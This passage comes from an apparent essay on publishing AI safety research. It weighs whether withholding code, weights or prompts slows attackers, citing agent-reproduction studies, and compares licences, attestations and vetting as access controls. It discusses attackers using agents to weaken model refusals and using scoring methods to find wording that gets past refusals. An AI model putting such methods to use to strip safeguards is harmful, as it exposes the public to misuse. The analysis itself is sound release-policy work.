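Readers also can't resolve some discrepancies in a table without seeing the underlying answers. At the ordinary model's reference checkpoint, 45 of the 60 answers to harmless prompts were at least partly helpful, and the other 15 scored zero. Yet the same table implies 12 refusals and 6 empty or nonsensical answers, for a total of 18. Perhaps annotators marked three answers as both refusals and empty or nonsensical, or counted some partly helpful answers as refusals. The discrepancy is minor, but publishing the answers would let readers check. It would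 carry almost no risk because the prompts were safe, but the release plan doesn't mention these answers.

### What withholding code still achieves

AI agents can now do some of the work of reproducing research. If an agent can rebuild an experiment from the paper alone, withholding the code is less of a burden on honest readers, but it also delays attackers for less time.

Salunkhe and colleagues tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose one result from each paper and fixed in advance how close an agent had to come to that result and how much computing it could use. The agents received the paper and whatever its authors had released. A separate language model graded each attempt from the logs and outputs, and accepted the agent's own verdict only if the evidence supported it.

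| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

The agent with the best overall score reproduced 14 papers in the first group, 9 in the second and 4 in the third. Only the difference between the first and third is statistically clear. Missing code therefore seems to matter a good deal, while the effect of missing weights is uncertain. But the groups contain different papers, and those without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons, so the figures can't show how withholding code would affect a given paper.

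These results probably also understate what agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and gave each agent only one attempt per paper. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available compute, so many agents gave up early. Including failed attempts, each confirmed reproduction cost an average of $66, which is low enough to allow many more attempts.

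Researchers are working to make agents better at replicating research. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had a coding agent reproduce work in twelve case studies and released the instructions they gave it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent trained specifically for replication. Its tasks include recreating 310 figures from 100 papers without seeing the originals.

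Human experts can also struggle without the original code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that experts scored 41% and the best agent 27% on an earlier benchmark that withheld it. People with more time have done better. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort, reported in 2019, that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code.

An attacker has an easier task than any of these researchers because the attacker only needs the technique to work, not to match a paper's numbers. The difference can be large. When authors had released code but no weights, the agent with the best overall score got at least a partial result for 22 of 33 papers but matched the target for only 9.

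Attackers can also easily tell whether they have succeeded. On papers without code, the agents' most common mistake, made in 38 of 132 attempts, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's results. An agent trying to weaken refusal could check its work by testing whether the model still refused.

Withholding code may therefore hinder honest readers more than attackers, especially when the method is as short as Lan and colleagues' interventions. It is a bigger obstacle when much of the work is getting a complicated system to run. The team reports that the jobs behind its published results took about 245 GPU-hours, while failed, cancelled, replaced and debugging jobs took another 396. Working code would spare an attacker many of those failures.

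Without released code, each attacker has to reproduce the technique independently, which keeps out people who lack a suitable agent or patience. This protection lasts only until someone posts a working version that others can use. A short delay can still be valuable if a developer uses it to prepare a fix, but authors shouldn't count on missing code to keep a published technique out of use for years.

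### Whom access controls stop

Authors can restrict a file without withholding it from everyone by attaching a licence, asking users to sign an attestation (a statement about who they are or what they will do), or checking applicants before giving them access. The table gives a judgement of how each of these controls is likely to work, because evidence about whom they have stopped is lacking.

| Control | Whom it probably stops | Who probably gets through |
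|---|---|---|
| Licence | Companies and universities that could face a lawsuit or a scandal | Anonymous users and anyone beyond the reach of a court |
| Signed attestation | Casual users, people unwilling to lie in writing, and some automated downloaders | Anyone willing to sign falsely |
| Vetted access | Strangers and people with no plausible research purpose | Impostors with good credentials, and anyone to whom an approved user leaks the file |

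*BioRefusalAudit* combines the first two. The project uses the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights and, unlike ordinary open-source licences, allows a civil claim against someone who breaks that condition. This could matter to a company that wanted to build the tool into a product, but much less to an attacker at home, since somebody would first have to discover the misuse and identify the attacker.

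A licence also does little to control how people use an idea. *BioRefusalAudit* explains how to calculate its score for the difference between what a model says and what happens inside it, and a reader could write a new program from that description. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could use such scores to look for wording that gets past a model's refusals. Its attestation protects the most sensitive prompts but not the scoring method.

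Attestations may be more useful against automated collection. Salunkhe and colleagues counted anything behind a sign-up form or permission request as unavailable to their agents. An agent that can fill in forms could get past some of these barriers, but it or its user would still have to make a false statement, which might leave a record.

Vetting is the strongest of the three controls because a person can refuse a request, but it takes the most work, since someone has to read applications for as long as the file is available. Students and independent researchers may have trouble proving that they are honest, while an attacker with a university post may be approved easily. Happe and Cito raise a similar concern about fairness when AI companies decide who may use a model's hacking abilities.

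The right control depends on the material. A licence is enough for plotting code, and an attestation suits a collection of harmful prompts that are mostly available elsewhere. A capable model with weak refusal needs at least vetting, and even that may be too little, because one leak would make the model permanently public.

### The missing comparison

None of the studies described here compares misuse after a redacted publication with misuse after a full one. The surveys record what authors wrote, and the reproduction tests measure whether agents can repeat ordinary research. Neither shows whether withholding a prompt, program or checkpoint has prevented any harm.

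Comparing misuse after redacted and unredacted papers would be misleading, because authors are more likely to redact the findings that worry them most. If misuse were more common after redacted papers, that might be because their findings were more dangerous to begin with. Much of the misuse would also take place on private computers, where nobody could count it.

Researchers could still measure part of the effect by giving agents redacted and full versions of the same papers. Some agents would try to weaken refusal in a small model with little dangerous knowledge, and others would try to check the papers' claims. Comparing how often they succeeded with each version would show how much redaction hinders attacks and how much it hinders verification, but not how many people would go on to cause harm.
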